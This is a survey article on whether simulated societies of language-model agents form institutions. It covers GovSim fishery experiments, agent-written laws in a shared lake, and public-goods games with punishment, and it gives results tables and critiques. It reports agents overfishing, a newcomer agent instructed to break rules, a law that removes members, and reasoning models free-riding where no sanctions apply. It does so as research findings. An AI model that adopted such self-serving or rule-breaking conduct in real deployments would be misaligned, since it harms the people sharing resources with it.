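# Institution formation in simulated societies of language-model agents

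## What an institution is, and what these simulations contain

Since about 2023, researchers have placed groups of language-model agents in small simulated worlds to see how they govern themselves. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a prompt, a memory and a set of permitted actions. The world usually contains a resource the agents must share, such as a fishery or a common fund. The researchers observe whether the agents settle on rules, where those rules come from and whether they change the agents' behavior.

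*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) puts five agents in charge of a lake for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and once those run out it leaves the game for good. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can yield only 28 units a round, enough for only four agents. After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short computer program. A checker tries the law on a copy of the world, the voters see a summary of what would change, and the law takes effect if a majority votes for it.

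In one run of that version, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a limit on the population. Whenever the stock fell below 60 per cent of the lake's capacity, the number of agents the lake could feed would be calculated as half the capacity divided by seven, rounded down, and any surplus agents would be removed, newest first. The law passed by three votes to two. The stock was above 60 per cent at the time, so no agent lost its place in the trial. One round later a member was removed under the law, and the group reached the last round without anyone starving.

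Whether that law deserves to be called an institution depends on what the word means, and economists have given two main answers.

### Rules, or expectations about other people

Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, divide the field into those who see institutions as rules and those who see them as equilibria. Douglass North gave the best-known statement of the rules view, defining institutions as "the rules of the game in a society". He included laws and constitutions, which a state enforces, and customs and codes of conduct, which group members enforce among themselves. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage forests and fishing grounds, arranged rules in levels. Operational rules govern day-to-day conduct, collective-choice rules govern how a group makes operational rules, and constitutional rules govern how it makes collective-choice rules. In Rehm's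 lake, a limit on the catch is an operational rule and the majority vote is a collective-choice rule. The agents can rewrite catch limits as often as they like, but they cannot change the majority requirement by passing a law.

Many rules have no effect, which is a problem for the rules view. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, cite a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers and was still on the books in 2010, when ten ministers proposed to repeal it. Greif and Kingston use the example of Massachusetts highways, where the speed limit is 65 miles an hour but the police sometimes stop a car doing 85 and never one doing 68. Ostrom distinguished between rules-in-form and rules-in-use. Greif and Kingston object that she treated enforcement as a cost and did not examine what the enforcers stand to gain, so her scheme cannot explain why only some rules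 bind.

The equilibrium view explains institutions through game theory, where an equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Americans drive on the right more because they expect everyone else to than because the law requires it. Randall Calvert took this view furthest, holding that "institution" is just a name for certain parts of certain equilibria. Avner Greif defines an institution more widely, as a system of beliefs, norms and expectations that together produce a regularity of behaviour. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, explains the disagreement by what the analyst takes as given. North fixes the rules and asks how people play under them, while Calvert and Andrew Schotter treat the rules as part of what rational play produces.

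Hindriks and Guala combine the two views in what they call "rules in equilibrium", which they illustrate with a small game. Two people want the same field. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each. If both keep off, they get 1 each. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. The game has two equilibria in which each player makes a fixed choice, one for each possible user, and the payoffs give no reason to choose one over the other. Now suppose both follow the rule that whoever came first may use the field. A latecomer who uses it anyway gets 0 instead of 1, and a first-comer who keeps off gets 1 instead of 2, so neither gains by breaking the rule. If each comes first half the time, each averages 1.5, whereas the two original equilibria give one player 2 and the other 1. The rule gives both players a signal to act on, but it works only while each expects the other to follow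 it.

They also require that the players be able to represent the rule in symbols. Male speckled wood butterflies follow the same first-come rule over patches of sunlight, and the intruder nearly always loses the skirmish. But people, unlike butterflies, can think of a different rule, put it into words and switch to it.

An institution, then, is a shared rule, lasting beyond one decision, that changes behaviour because members expect others to follow or enforce it. As a test for simulations this comes apart into four conditions:

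1. The members share the rule: they know it and take it to apply to the group.
2. It lasts beyond the decision that produced it.
3. It alters what they do, compared with what they would have done without it.
4. They go along with it because they expect others to comply or expect someone to enforce it.

The population law meets the first three criteria fairly easily. All five agents voted on it, the program applied it every round, and it removed a member, which reduced the demand on the lake. The fourth is less clear because the program carried out the removal, with no effort or sacrifice from any agent as enforcer. The case therefore doesn't show why an enforcer would act, which is the central question in the equilibrium view, and the law begins to look like a change in the physics of the lake. It still seems fair to count it, since the program's enforcement was part of what the agents were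 voting for. But it is weak evidence on whether the same agents would keep a rule they had to enforce themselves.

*NomicLaw* (2025) describes a game that fails the test. Agents read a short dilemma about regulating AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a legal rule, justifies it and votes for one proposal, with ten points for a winning proposal and five for a tie. As Rehm points out, the game never executes the winning rule. The game can show how agents argue and whom they support, but it includes no conduct that the rule could change.

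Norms and conventions can both pass the test. A norm is an informal rule about how members ought to act, upheld by approval, blame or imitation. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which people follow because others do. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions this way in 1969, and his stock example is which side of the road to drive on, a choice with no moral weight of its own. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes each agent's private view of a proper catch from the group norm, which is the expectation that the whole group has adopted, so five agents who privately favour restraint do not yet have a group norm if none of them expects it of the others.

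### What an agent is made of

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code. It assembles the prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply, carries out whatever action the reply contains and starts again with the result. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so what an agent "remembers" is text that the harness has stored and put back into the prompt.

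Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations built this way and found a fairly standard set of parts: a persona, a memory, often a planning step, and actions that change the world, change the agent's own state or send a message. Personas can contain little detail. *Project Sid* (2024), which places its agents in the video game Minecraft, gives the full configuration of an agent called Builder_Axel: a starting position, an inventory of some wood and thirty units of stone, and four sentences about being a builder and getting materials.

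The other half of a simulation is whatever turns an action into a consequence. In Rehm's lake this is arithmetic. If S is the stock, H the total catch and C the capacity in the next round, then

next stock = min(C, 2 × max(0, S − H)).

After each round, the stock left in the lake doubles, up to the lake's capacity of 100. If five agents take 7 each from a full lake, 65 remain and the lake refills. If they take 15 each, 25 remain and the next round starts with 50. The sustainable harvest is the largest total take after which the stock grows back to its previous level. For a full lake, it is 50.

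Other simulations use a language model to enforce rules. In *Law in Silico* (2025), one model-driven module decides whether an agent has broken a law and another sets the penalty. A model may interpret the same rule differently from one case to the next, whereas arithmetic applies it identically every time, so "enforcement" can mean quite different things in two papers that report it.

All of these mechanisms help determine a simulation's results. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) argues that if the same agents with the same payoffs reach different totals when a market's rules of exchange change, the totals depend on both the agents and the rules. Researchers who treat those rules as implementation details leave out part of the experiment.

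### Shared resources and Ostrom's eight principles

Many of the experiments give the agents a common-pool resource, such as a fishery. It is hard to keep users out of such a resource, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. A fisher keeps all of an extra fish but bears only part of the loss, so a group can empty a lake that every member wants to keep full. The usual template is GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced and Rehm extended.

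People do sometimes avoid this outcome. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared communities that had kept a shared resource going for a long time with others that had failed, and she drew out eight design principles:

1. Users know who may draw on the resource and where its edges lie.
2. The rules on taking suit local conditions, and what users contribute is in proportion to what they receive.
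3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise themselves.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance comes in layers, with small groups inside larger ones.

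Simulations borrow selectively from this list. Gupta and colleagues cite collective choice, monitoring and graduated sanctions, but the sanctions in their payoff equation aren't graduated. Each punishment deducts a fixed amount from the punisher's payoff and a fixed amount from the offender's, whether the offence is the first or the tenth. In Rehm's lake simulation, monitoring takes no effort from the agents because the program counts every fish. The last two principles assume a wider world around the users, which a simulation of only five agents and a lake doesn't include.

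Greif and Kingston also cite Ostrom's finding that workable rules were more likely where the users were few, had long time horizons and had similar interests. Five agents with identical needs meet the first and third conditions, but twelve rounds is a short time horizon. Given Ostrom's finding, success in that setting would not be surprising, so a failure is more informative.

### Who supplied the rule

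Supplied rules are those the experimenter sets. *Law in Silico* can load a real criminal code into its simulated society, and the agents then live under it as given. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, count rules and governance among the four properties a genuine society of agents needs. They mainly mean supplied rules, constraints that the hosting system or platform imposes.

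Chosen rules are those that agents pick from a menu. One task in *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of games for testing social behaviour, has five agents play a public-goods game, in which each player gains by keeping money that would benefit the group more if contributed. In each of eight periods, the agents vote on a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 and a sanction strength of 0, 1 or 2. They then contribute anything from 0 to 10 and may pay 1 to cut another player's payoff by the sanction strength. The menu allows nine regimes, including three with a sanction strength of 0, where paying to punish has no effect on the other player's payoff. The agents choose the regime, but the designers supplied the idea of a minimum with a penalty attached.

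Agent-written rules are those the agents compose themselves, like the population law. They can be in plain English as well as code. In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, for example, each agent proposes a short norm, the group votes, every agent receives the winning sentence word for word, and the agents judge for themselves whether a peer has kept to it. In both cases, a proposal becomes a binding rule only at ratification, the vote to adopt it.

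Some designs fall between these types. *Law in Silico* also has a legislative module, which reviews the agents' lawsuits at set intervals and adds, amends or repeals laws. A language model writes those laws, but the agents bound by them do not draft or ratify them.

The interface also limits which institutions agents can create, even where they seem to write them entirely themselves. Rehm argues that the experimenter supplies only the interface and the sandbox rules while the agents supply the institutions, but a law in the lake simulation can affect only catch limits, penalties, accounts, the treasury and membership. Agents can easily write a law that exiles a member, because laws can change membership, but a market in quotas is hard to create because no action lets one agent sell its fishing rights to another.

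### Copying, inventing or failing

A simulation can end in reproduction, where the agents adopt an institution that people already have, even if they word it differently. It can also end in invention, where a rule passes the four-part test and has no close human counterpart. Or the agents can fail to coordinate, either because they agree on nothing or because they agree but behave as before. Stable behaviour can still count as a failure to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Hindriks and Guala deny that it is an institution, because neither player needs to pay attention to the other. Agents who all fish as fast as they can are in a similar position.

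Distinguishing a reproduced institution from an invented one requires a way to compare institutions. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a checklist of the ways two institutions can differ. It lists rights separately, because two schemes with identical procedures are different institutions if they assign ownership, duties or payment claims differently. Under the paper's criteria, an institution should also be identifiable from how it operates, not only from its declared rules. The paper acknowledges that the checklist is biased because it condenses institutions that humans have already named and studied. It might not capture an arrangement unlike any human institution.

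The population law looks like reproduction. "Newest out first" is a familiar rule for redundancies, and the comment in the code gives the usual reason, to protect the established community. But all five agents at the lake appear to have started in the same round, so none was newer than another, and the program would have fallen back on the order in which it happened to list them. An agent reasoning only from its situation would have had little reason to write that rule.

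*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that traditional simulated agents typically follow rules that the researcher specifies. Larooij and Törnberg describe them as bundles of if-then statements or simple optimisers. Gupta and colleagues built both rule-based and language-model agents. Their rule-based agents register a violation whenever a catch exceeds the group's cap, punish it with a given probability and take the median of everyone's proposals as the next cap. Their language-model agents read a brief summary of what a few peers did and decide whom, if anyone, to punish.

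A rule-based agent has no concept of a quota unless a programmer supplies one, whereas a language model has been trained on text about quotas, parliaments, strikes and banishment, and quite possibly about Ostrom's work. Larooij and Törnberg warn that such models may draw on prior knowledge to replay events when the modeller wanted the dynamics to arise in the simulation. A narrower concern is contamination, the possibility that agents repeat an experiment described in their training data instead of responding to the situation.

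## Sharing a fishery by agreement alone: GovSim

The original GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) tests how well agents can share a fishery through spoken agreement alone. Five agents fish the same lake for up to twelve months. They have no laws, votes or fines, so they can restrain one another only by talking. Rehm later let agents in this fishery pass laws, and other researchers have added elected leaders.

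### One month at the lake

In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues built for *Cooperate or Collapse*, each month starts with the harvest. Each of the five agents privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program removes all the catches at once, so no agent gains by going first. If the agents together ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none are left.

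A moderator called the mayor then reads out what each agent caught. The agents discuss the catches in a group chat, where each speaker either chooses the next speaker or ends the conversation. Afterwards each agent writes down what it needs to remember for planning, and the harness puts these notes into later prompts. One sample note records that the community agreed on a limit of 10 tons per person. Finally the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and the run ends.

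All five agents read the same rules. A ton of fish earns a thousand dollars, and each fisherman wants to maximise his income "in the long run over many months". The rules give no end date, so no agent knows when it could safely empty the lake. The researchers say they worded the rules to avoid pushing agents towards either cooperation or greed. But the rules include a note that the fishermen can negotiate at the monthly meeting, and a worked example in which five fishermen take 30 tons from a stock of 90 and the lake refills.

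### The sustainable harvest

With h for the stock at the start of a month, g for the growth factor and x for the total catch, the sustainable harvest f is:

f = max { x : g × (h − x) ≥ h }

In GovSim, g is 2, so f is half the stock. Five agents can take 50 tons from a full lake of 100 tons, or 10 tons each. The remaining 50 tons double back to 100, so the agents can repeat this every month indefinitely.

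If each takes 15, the stock is down to 50 after one month. The next month they ask for another 75 tons, the lake holds only 50, and they empty it. Each agent ends up with 25 tons in all, when 10 a month would have brought in 120 over the year. Even one ton too many per head is enough to destroy the lake, only more slowly:

| Catch per agent | Stock, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
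|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 15 tons | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same arithmetic shows why an agent would be tempted to overfish. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The lake starts the next month at 80 tons, and the sustainable catch falls from 10 tons to 8 for every agent. The fifth agent gains 10 tons but bears only a fifth of the damage.

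### What the 2024 study found

Piatti and colleagues used the same arithmetic in three stories. The first is the fishery, the second is a pasture where shepherds decide how many flocks to graze, and the third is a river where factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make. Each pallet pollutes one per cent of the water. They tested about fifteen models from 2023 and 2024, with five copies of one model in each group and five runs per story.

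GovSim uses six measures. Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, and survival rate is the share of runs that reach month twelve. Total gain is what an agent collects over the run, and efficiency compares the group's catch with the most it could have taken sustainably. Equality is how evenly the agents shared the catch, and over-usage is the percentage of individual decisions that exceed the sustainable level.

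The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a survival rate of 53.3 per cent. That figure pools the three stories, and separating them changes the picture:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
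| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

No other model kept any of the resources going for the full year. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run but the pasture in none, although the two are the same problem. The researchers suggest that the fishery is easier because it has only one quantity to track, fish, while the pasture has both sheep and grass.

Eight of the models emptied the lake in the first month of every run. The agents cannot talk until after the first harvest, as Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. These runs therefore don't show whether the eight models could have made or kept an agreement.

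Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model and got the same passes and failures as the original. They also found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer open-weight model, lasted all twelve months. Later work weakens the claim that only the largest models can manage the lake. Silverio et al. (2026) found in *Reproducibility Study* that a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that succeeded in 2024, could sustain the resource. It had learned to reason from a larger model's output. Its success fits the finding in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

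### Why the lakes emptied

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out how greedy catches will affect the group over time. To test this, they gave each model four sets of 150 short problems outside the simulation. The model had to predict next month's stock, choose its own catch, calculate the sustainable catch when told to assume that everyone takes the same amount, and calculate it again without being told this. Scores on all four sets predicted survival time, and scores on choosing a catch predicted it best, explaining 92 per cent of the variation between models.

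Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a stronger model tends to be better at everything. The scores of one model, Llama-3-70B, are more informative. In the fishery version, it calculated the sustainable catch correctly every time when told to assume equal shares, and 76 per cent of the time without that help. When asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount 4 per cent of the time, and in the simulation it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. It also predicted next month's stock correctly only 16 per cent of the time. The researchers' explanation therefore isn't wrong, but "inability" covers both poor prediction and a failure to work out the sustainable catch unless asked.

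The GovSim researchers tried a remedy based on universalization, the idea in moral philosophy that one should judge an act by what would happen if everybody did it. They added one sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, it said that if everyone fished more than F tons, the lake's fish population would shrink the next month. The program replaced F with the sustainable catch. Average survival rose by four months across the models and stories. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku went from no successful runs to five out of five.

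The sentence gives the agents the answer, including the numerical limit, instead of asking them to reason about everybody doing the same. Silverio et al. tested whether the gain came from the moral principle or the number, and concluded that it came mainly from the number. Prompts with explicit figures consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones. In Curvo et al.'s experiments, GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence, but with it each agent collected the full 120 tons. With two small Llama models, the fishery still collapsed immediately when the prompt included the number, so knowing the limit is not always enough.

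van Erven and colleagues found that older models gained a good deal from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implicit. This is what one would expect if newer models do the calculation unprompted. It also means that collapse rates from 2024 are a poor guide to current models.

### Silence and a greedy newcomer

If agreement prevents overfishing, groups that cannot talk should do worse. Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models with survival rates above 10 per cent. Over-usage rose by 22 per cent, and they concluded that communication is key to success.

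Their survival figures are less clear. At the lake, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted all twelve months without discussion, and Qwen-110B lasted 10.2 months without it and 6.6 with it. Averaged over all the stories, survival was about one month shorter without discussion, a difference that could easily be chance. Some individual drops were much larger. GPT-4o's survival in the pollution story fell from 9.2 months to 2.4, and Claude 3 Opus's survival on the pasture fell from 10.2 to 2.3. In other cases, agents survived longer without discussion, as on the river, where Claude 3 Opus lasted 3.8 months without it and only one month with it.

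Even at the lake, GPT-4o agents overfished in 32 per cent of their decisions when they could not talk, compared with 0.35 per cent when they could. The fish stock presumably survived because it recovers quickly. A group that has cut it to 50 tons can restore it to 100 by not fishing for a month.

Another experiment added an agent who had no part in the agreement. Four GPT-4o agents fished for three months, and then a fifth joined with instructions to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish were left. Across the three scenarios (fishery, pasture and river), the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. With the newcomer present, every fishery run survived, but no pasture or river run did.

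In one of the published conversations, the newcomer, Luke, takes 40 of the group's 80 tons in a month. Another agent, John, says he is worried and asks Luke to consider changing his approach, and Luke replies that he is open to a more balanced strategy. In the plotted run, the newcomer starts with large catches and then reduces them, although the others had no means of fining or excluding him. This is an encouraging sign that talk can curb overfishing, but the original four had been told that they cared about their village and its people. The ordinary agents' prompts had no such line, so the experiment changed the group as well as adding a newcomer.

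Curvo and colleagues ran a version of this without telling any agent to be greedy. They mixed GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes when left to itself, with stronger models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took too much in the first month, heard the others propose a limit, and cut its catch. Those groups lasted all twelve months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents out of five, one run in three survived, and with three or more the fish ran out almost immediately. The fish also ran out when one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four GPT-4-turbo agents, after fewer than four months on average. The other agents could persuade GPT-4o-mini to fish less, but sometimes too late to prevent a collapse.

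### Larger groups that cannot talk

Five agents can talk together and keep track of who took what. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents that could do neither. The researchers asked three recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. The programs then played against each other for twenty rounds, and each received only the number of others that had cooperated in the previous round.

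In their shared-resource game, a restrained player takes half of its equal share of the stock and an aggressive player takes the whole share. The resource stays at full capacity if everyone is restrained, but is permanently depleted if everyone is aggressive in even one round at full stock.

In groups of 64, Gemini's group-minded strategies reached only half of the attainable welfare, even with no selfish strategies present. The other two models' group-minded strategies did well at every group size.

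The researchers then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and the attitude of anyone doing better. After 2,000 generations, groups of 4 playing the shared-resource game achieved 91 per cent of the attainable welfare and groups of 64 achieved 15 per cent. In the small groups, 56 per cent of users had group-minded strategies, compared with 19 per cent in the large ones. The researchers think small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only cooperators, which almost never happens in a group of 64, and these cooperators earn so much that others copy them.

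This setup differed from GovSim in more than the number of players. The players were anonymous and could not speak, and half of the starting strategies were selfish by instruction. The result shows that these models' ability to work out a sustainable catch offers little protection once selfish strategies do better and nobody can identify or talk to the players using them. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments would need institutions to support cooperation, such as reputations, channels for communication or limits on what agents can do.

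### A quota, or five agents doing the same sum?

When five GovSim agents agree to take 10 tons each a month and do so for a year, their spoken quota easily meets the first two conditions of the four-part test, because all five hear the limit and the harness carries their notes into later months. It is disputed whether the quota meets the third and fourth conditions, which require that it change what the agents catch and that they keep to it because of what they expect from the others.

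The agents may each have done the same calculation rather than reached an agreement. They are five copies of one model, reading the same rules and looking at the same lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that GovSim gives them symmetric roles and identical rights to the resource. Half of 100 divided by five is 10, and an equal split is the obvious focal point, so each agent could choose 10 independently. In one published conversation between GPT-4 agents, the mayor reports catches of 10, 10, 9, 10 and 10 before John suggests that they might consider a limit. The two strongest models also kept the fishery from collapsing without any conversation.

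Some evidence also suggests that agents respond more to the state of the resource than to each other. When GPT-4o-mini overfished in the mixed groups, the stronger agents caught less to protect the lake. An agent that kept a quota only because others did would have been more likely to abandon it. Willis and colleagues noticed something similar when they read the strategies for their resource game, which seemed to depend much more on the remaining stock than on what other players had done.

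However, the arithmetic does not always predict what the groups settle on. In the same GPT-4 conversation, Kate proposes a collective limit of 40 tons, although the arithmetic gives 50. A group that adopts such a safety margin has agreed on a limit that the arithmetic alone did not determine. Without communication, GPT-4o overfished far more often and did much worse on the river, so talking clearly changed that model's behaviour. In the mixed groups, a GPT-4o-mini agent comes close to stating the fourth condition explicitly when, after taking 20 tons, it promises to "stick to 10 tons next month if everyone else does the same."

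That promise is harder to accept at face value because the number alone had such a large effect. John warns the overfishing agent about what happens if everyone takes more, then gives a figure of 10 tons each. This is almost exactly the universalization sentence, except that it comes from another agent instead of the researchers' prompt. When the researchers supplied the figure, GPT-4o-mini took an average of 10 tons a month, beginning with a harvest before any discussion. In both cases, the model may have been following information rather than keeping a promise.

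The agents' safety margins are open to a similar doubt. GPT-4o agents at the lake averaged just under 6 tons a month each in both the original study and the reproduction. The worked example in the rules has five fishermen taking 30 tons, which is also 6 each. The match could be a coincidence, but the average rose to nearly 10 when the researchers added the sentence stating the sustainable catch. If the agents were following whichever figure the prompt contained, the experimenters had supplied a good part of the rule.

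On balance, the successful fisheries look more like agents each doing the same calculation than like an institution. The evidence for an institution is stronger for GPT-4o in the river scenario and for the mixed groups, where talk changed what agents did. Even there, the fourth condition remains unproven. An experimenter could test it by keeping the stock fixed and telling an agent that the others intend to break the quota. If the agent's catch stays the same, it was not relying on the others to keep to the quota.

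Another good test would be to make the agents unequal. The arithmetic determines how much the group can take but not who should get it, and equal shares are an obvious answer only while everyone has the same needs and rights. Curvo and colleagues found a hint of what agents do when the job is less pleasant. They kept the mathematics the same but turned the fishery into a shared house where rubbish piles up and someone has to remove it. Nearly every model now lasted the year, including several that had emptied the lake immediately. The agents also began to discuss taking turns, which they had never done over fish and which the researchers observe is how people commonly share household chores. They did not always follow the rota, but a rota assigns different duties to different members at different times, which no agent can work out from the size of the pile.

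## Punishment and submission to an authority

The fishermen in GovSim could complain about a large catch, but they could not punish the agent who took it. Other simulations give agents that power. In some, any agent can spend its own money to punish another. In others, one agent rules the rest, either because they submitted to it or because the experimenter put it in charge.

### What people do when they can punish

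Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) took the title of *Covenants with and without a Sword* from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that agreements are only words unless backed by a sword. They gave groups of eight people a shared resource to draw on and measured each group's earnings as a share of the maximum possible.

Groups that could neither talk nor fine one another earned 21 per cent. Talking before every round raised this to 73 per cent, even without fines. Groups that could fine but not talk earned 37 per cent, but only 9 per cent after subtracting the fines and the fees people paid to impose them. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt a system of fines did best, earning 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after those costs.

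Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested costly punishment, in which players pay to reduce another player's payoff. Groups of four played a public-goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Contributions fell over the rounds without punishment, but when punishment was allowed and the groups stayed the same, more than four-fifths of the players were contributing everything by the last round. Players also punished low contributors when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, although they could not expect to gain if those contributors gave more later.

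Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people choose each round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. Many preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the final rounds 92.9 per cent had joined the group with them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language-model agents the same choice.

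### One round of the game

Seven agents play for fifteen rounds. Each round, an agent picks a group, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into that group's common project. The program multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members, whatever each put in. With e for the endowment, c for the agent's own contribution, α for the multiplier and N for the number of members, an agent earns:

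payoff = (e − c) + α × (total contributions) / N

If all seven agents are in one group, a token in the project grows to 1.6 tokens, but the agent that contributed it gets back only a seventh of that, about 0.23. It loses 0.77 of a token and the other six gain 1.37 between them. The payoffs for contributing everything or nothing are:

| | Agent contributes 20 | Agent contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The other six contribute 20 each | 32.0 | 47.4 |
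| The other six contribute 0 each | 4.6 | 20.0 |

In both rows, an agent earns 15.4 more tokens by keeping the money, so an agent that maximizes only this round's payoff contributes nothing. If all seven agents do this, each earns 20 tokens instead of 32.

Members of the sanctioning group then have another 20 tokens to spend on each other, and keep whatever they don't spend. Judging by the sample data in the prompts, agents in the other group receive the same 20 tokens, so joining the sanctioning group doesn't itself earn an agent more. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes three from the target. If one agent keeps everything while six contribute in full, and each of the six spends one token on punishing the free rider, it loses 18 and ends up with 29.4, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing.

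Five tokens would not be quite enough, since they would leave it with 32.4. But punishment creates a second dilemma of the same kind as the first, because each of the six would rather enjoy the better behaviour while the others pay for enforcement.

### Which models join, and who punishes

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared four ordinary models with five versions of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All seven agents in a run used the same model. They could not talk, and the program gave them new identifiers every round, so no agent could build a reputation or pursue a grudge. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

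| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk et al.) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
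| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The four ordinary models all contributed more on average than any reasoning model, and none free-rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning can damage cooperation, but the title of their paper claims more than their table shows. At low and medium effort, o3-mini rarely or never free-rode and mostly contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened. Its average contribution also rose with the effort setting, whereas one would expect it to fall if more reasoning meant less cooperation. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, so o1-mini was the only model that free-rode heavily across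 repeated runs.

Nearly all the models punished much less than people do. People handed out five punishments for every three rewards, while every model rewarded more often than it punished and GPT-4o never punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. o3-mini at high effort punished the most relative to its rewards and earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

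The agents' written explanations suggest one reason they held back. A GPT-4o classifier found a wish to avoid punishment or retaliation in 31 per cent of the cooperative models' explanations of their sanctioning decisions. Because identifiers changed, a punished agent could not have recognised its punisher in a later round, which should have reduced that fear.

### Why the reasoning models kept their money

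When o1-mini explained a contribution of zero, it noted that the group it had joined could not enforce cooperation, so keeping everything would pay best. The same classifier found arguments for cooperation in 91.5 per cent of the cooperative models' contribution decisions and in 28.1 per cent of o1-mini's. It found explicit free-riding arguments in 0.1 per cent of the cooperative models' decisions and in 28.3 per cent of o1-mini's. The models gave these reasons along with their choices, and the reasons partly restate the choices, so the figures are weak evidence about what caused the choices.

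The table suggests that o3-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini contributed where others could punish them and kept their tokens where nobody could. At high effort, o3-mini chose the group without sanctions 29.5 per cent of the time and contributed 5 tokens or less 29.5 per cent of the time. For o1-preview the figures are 52.4 and 51.4 per cent, and for o1-mini 72 and 69.3 per cent. Averages cannot prove that the models made their low contributions in the group without sanctions, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

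Much of the free-riding may have come from the choice of group. Avoiding complexity appeared as a reason in 27 per cent of o1-mini's explanations for its choice, and avoiding risk in 37 per cent. The cooperative models seldom gave either reason. After choosing a group, o1-mini behaved in a way that was close to maximising its own payoff.

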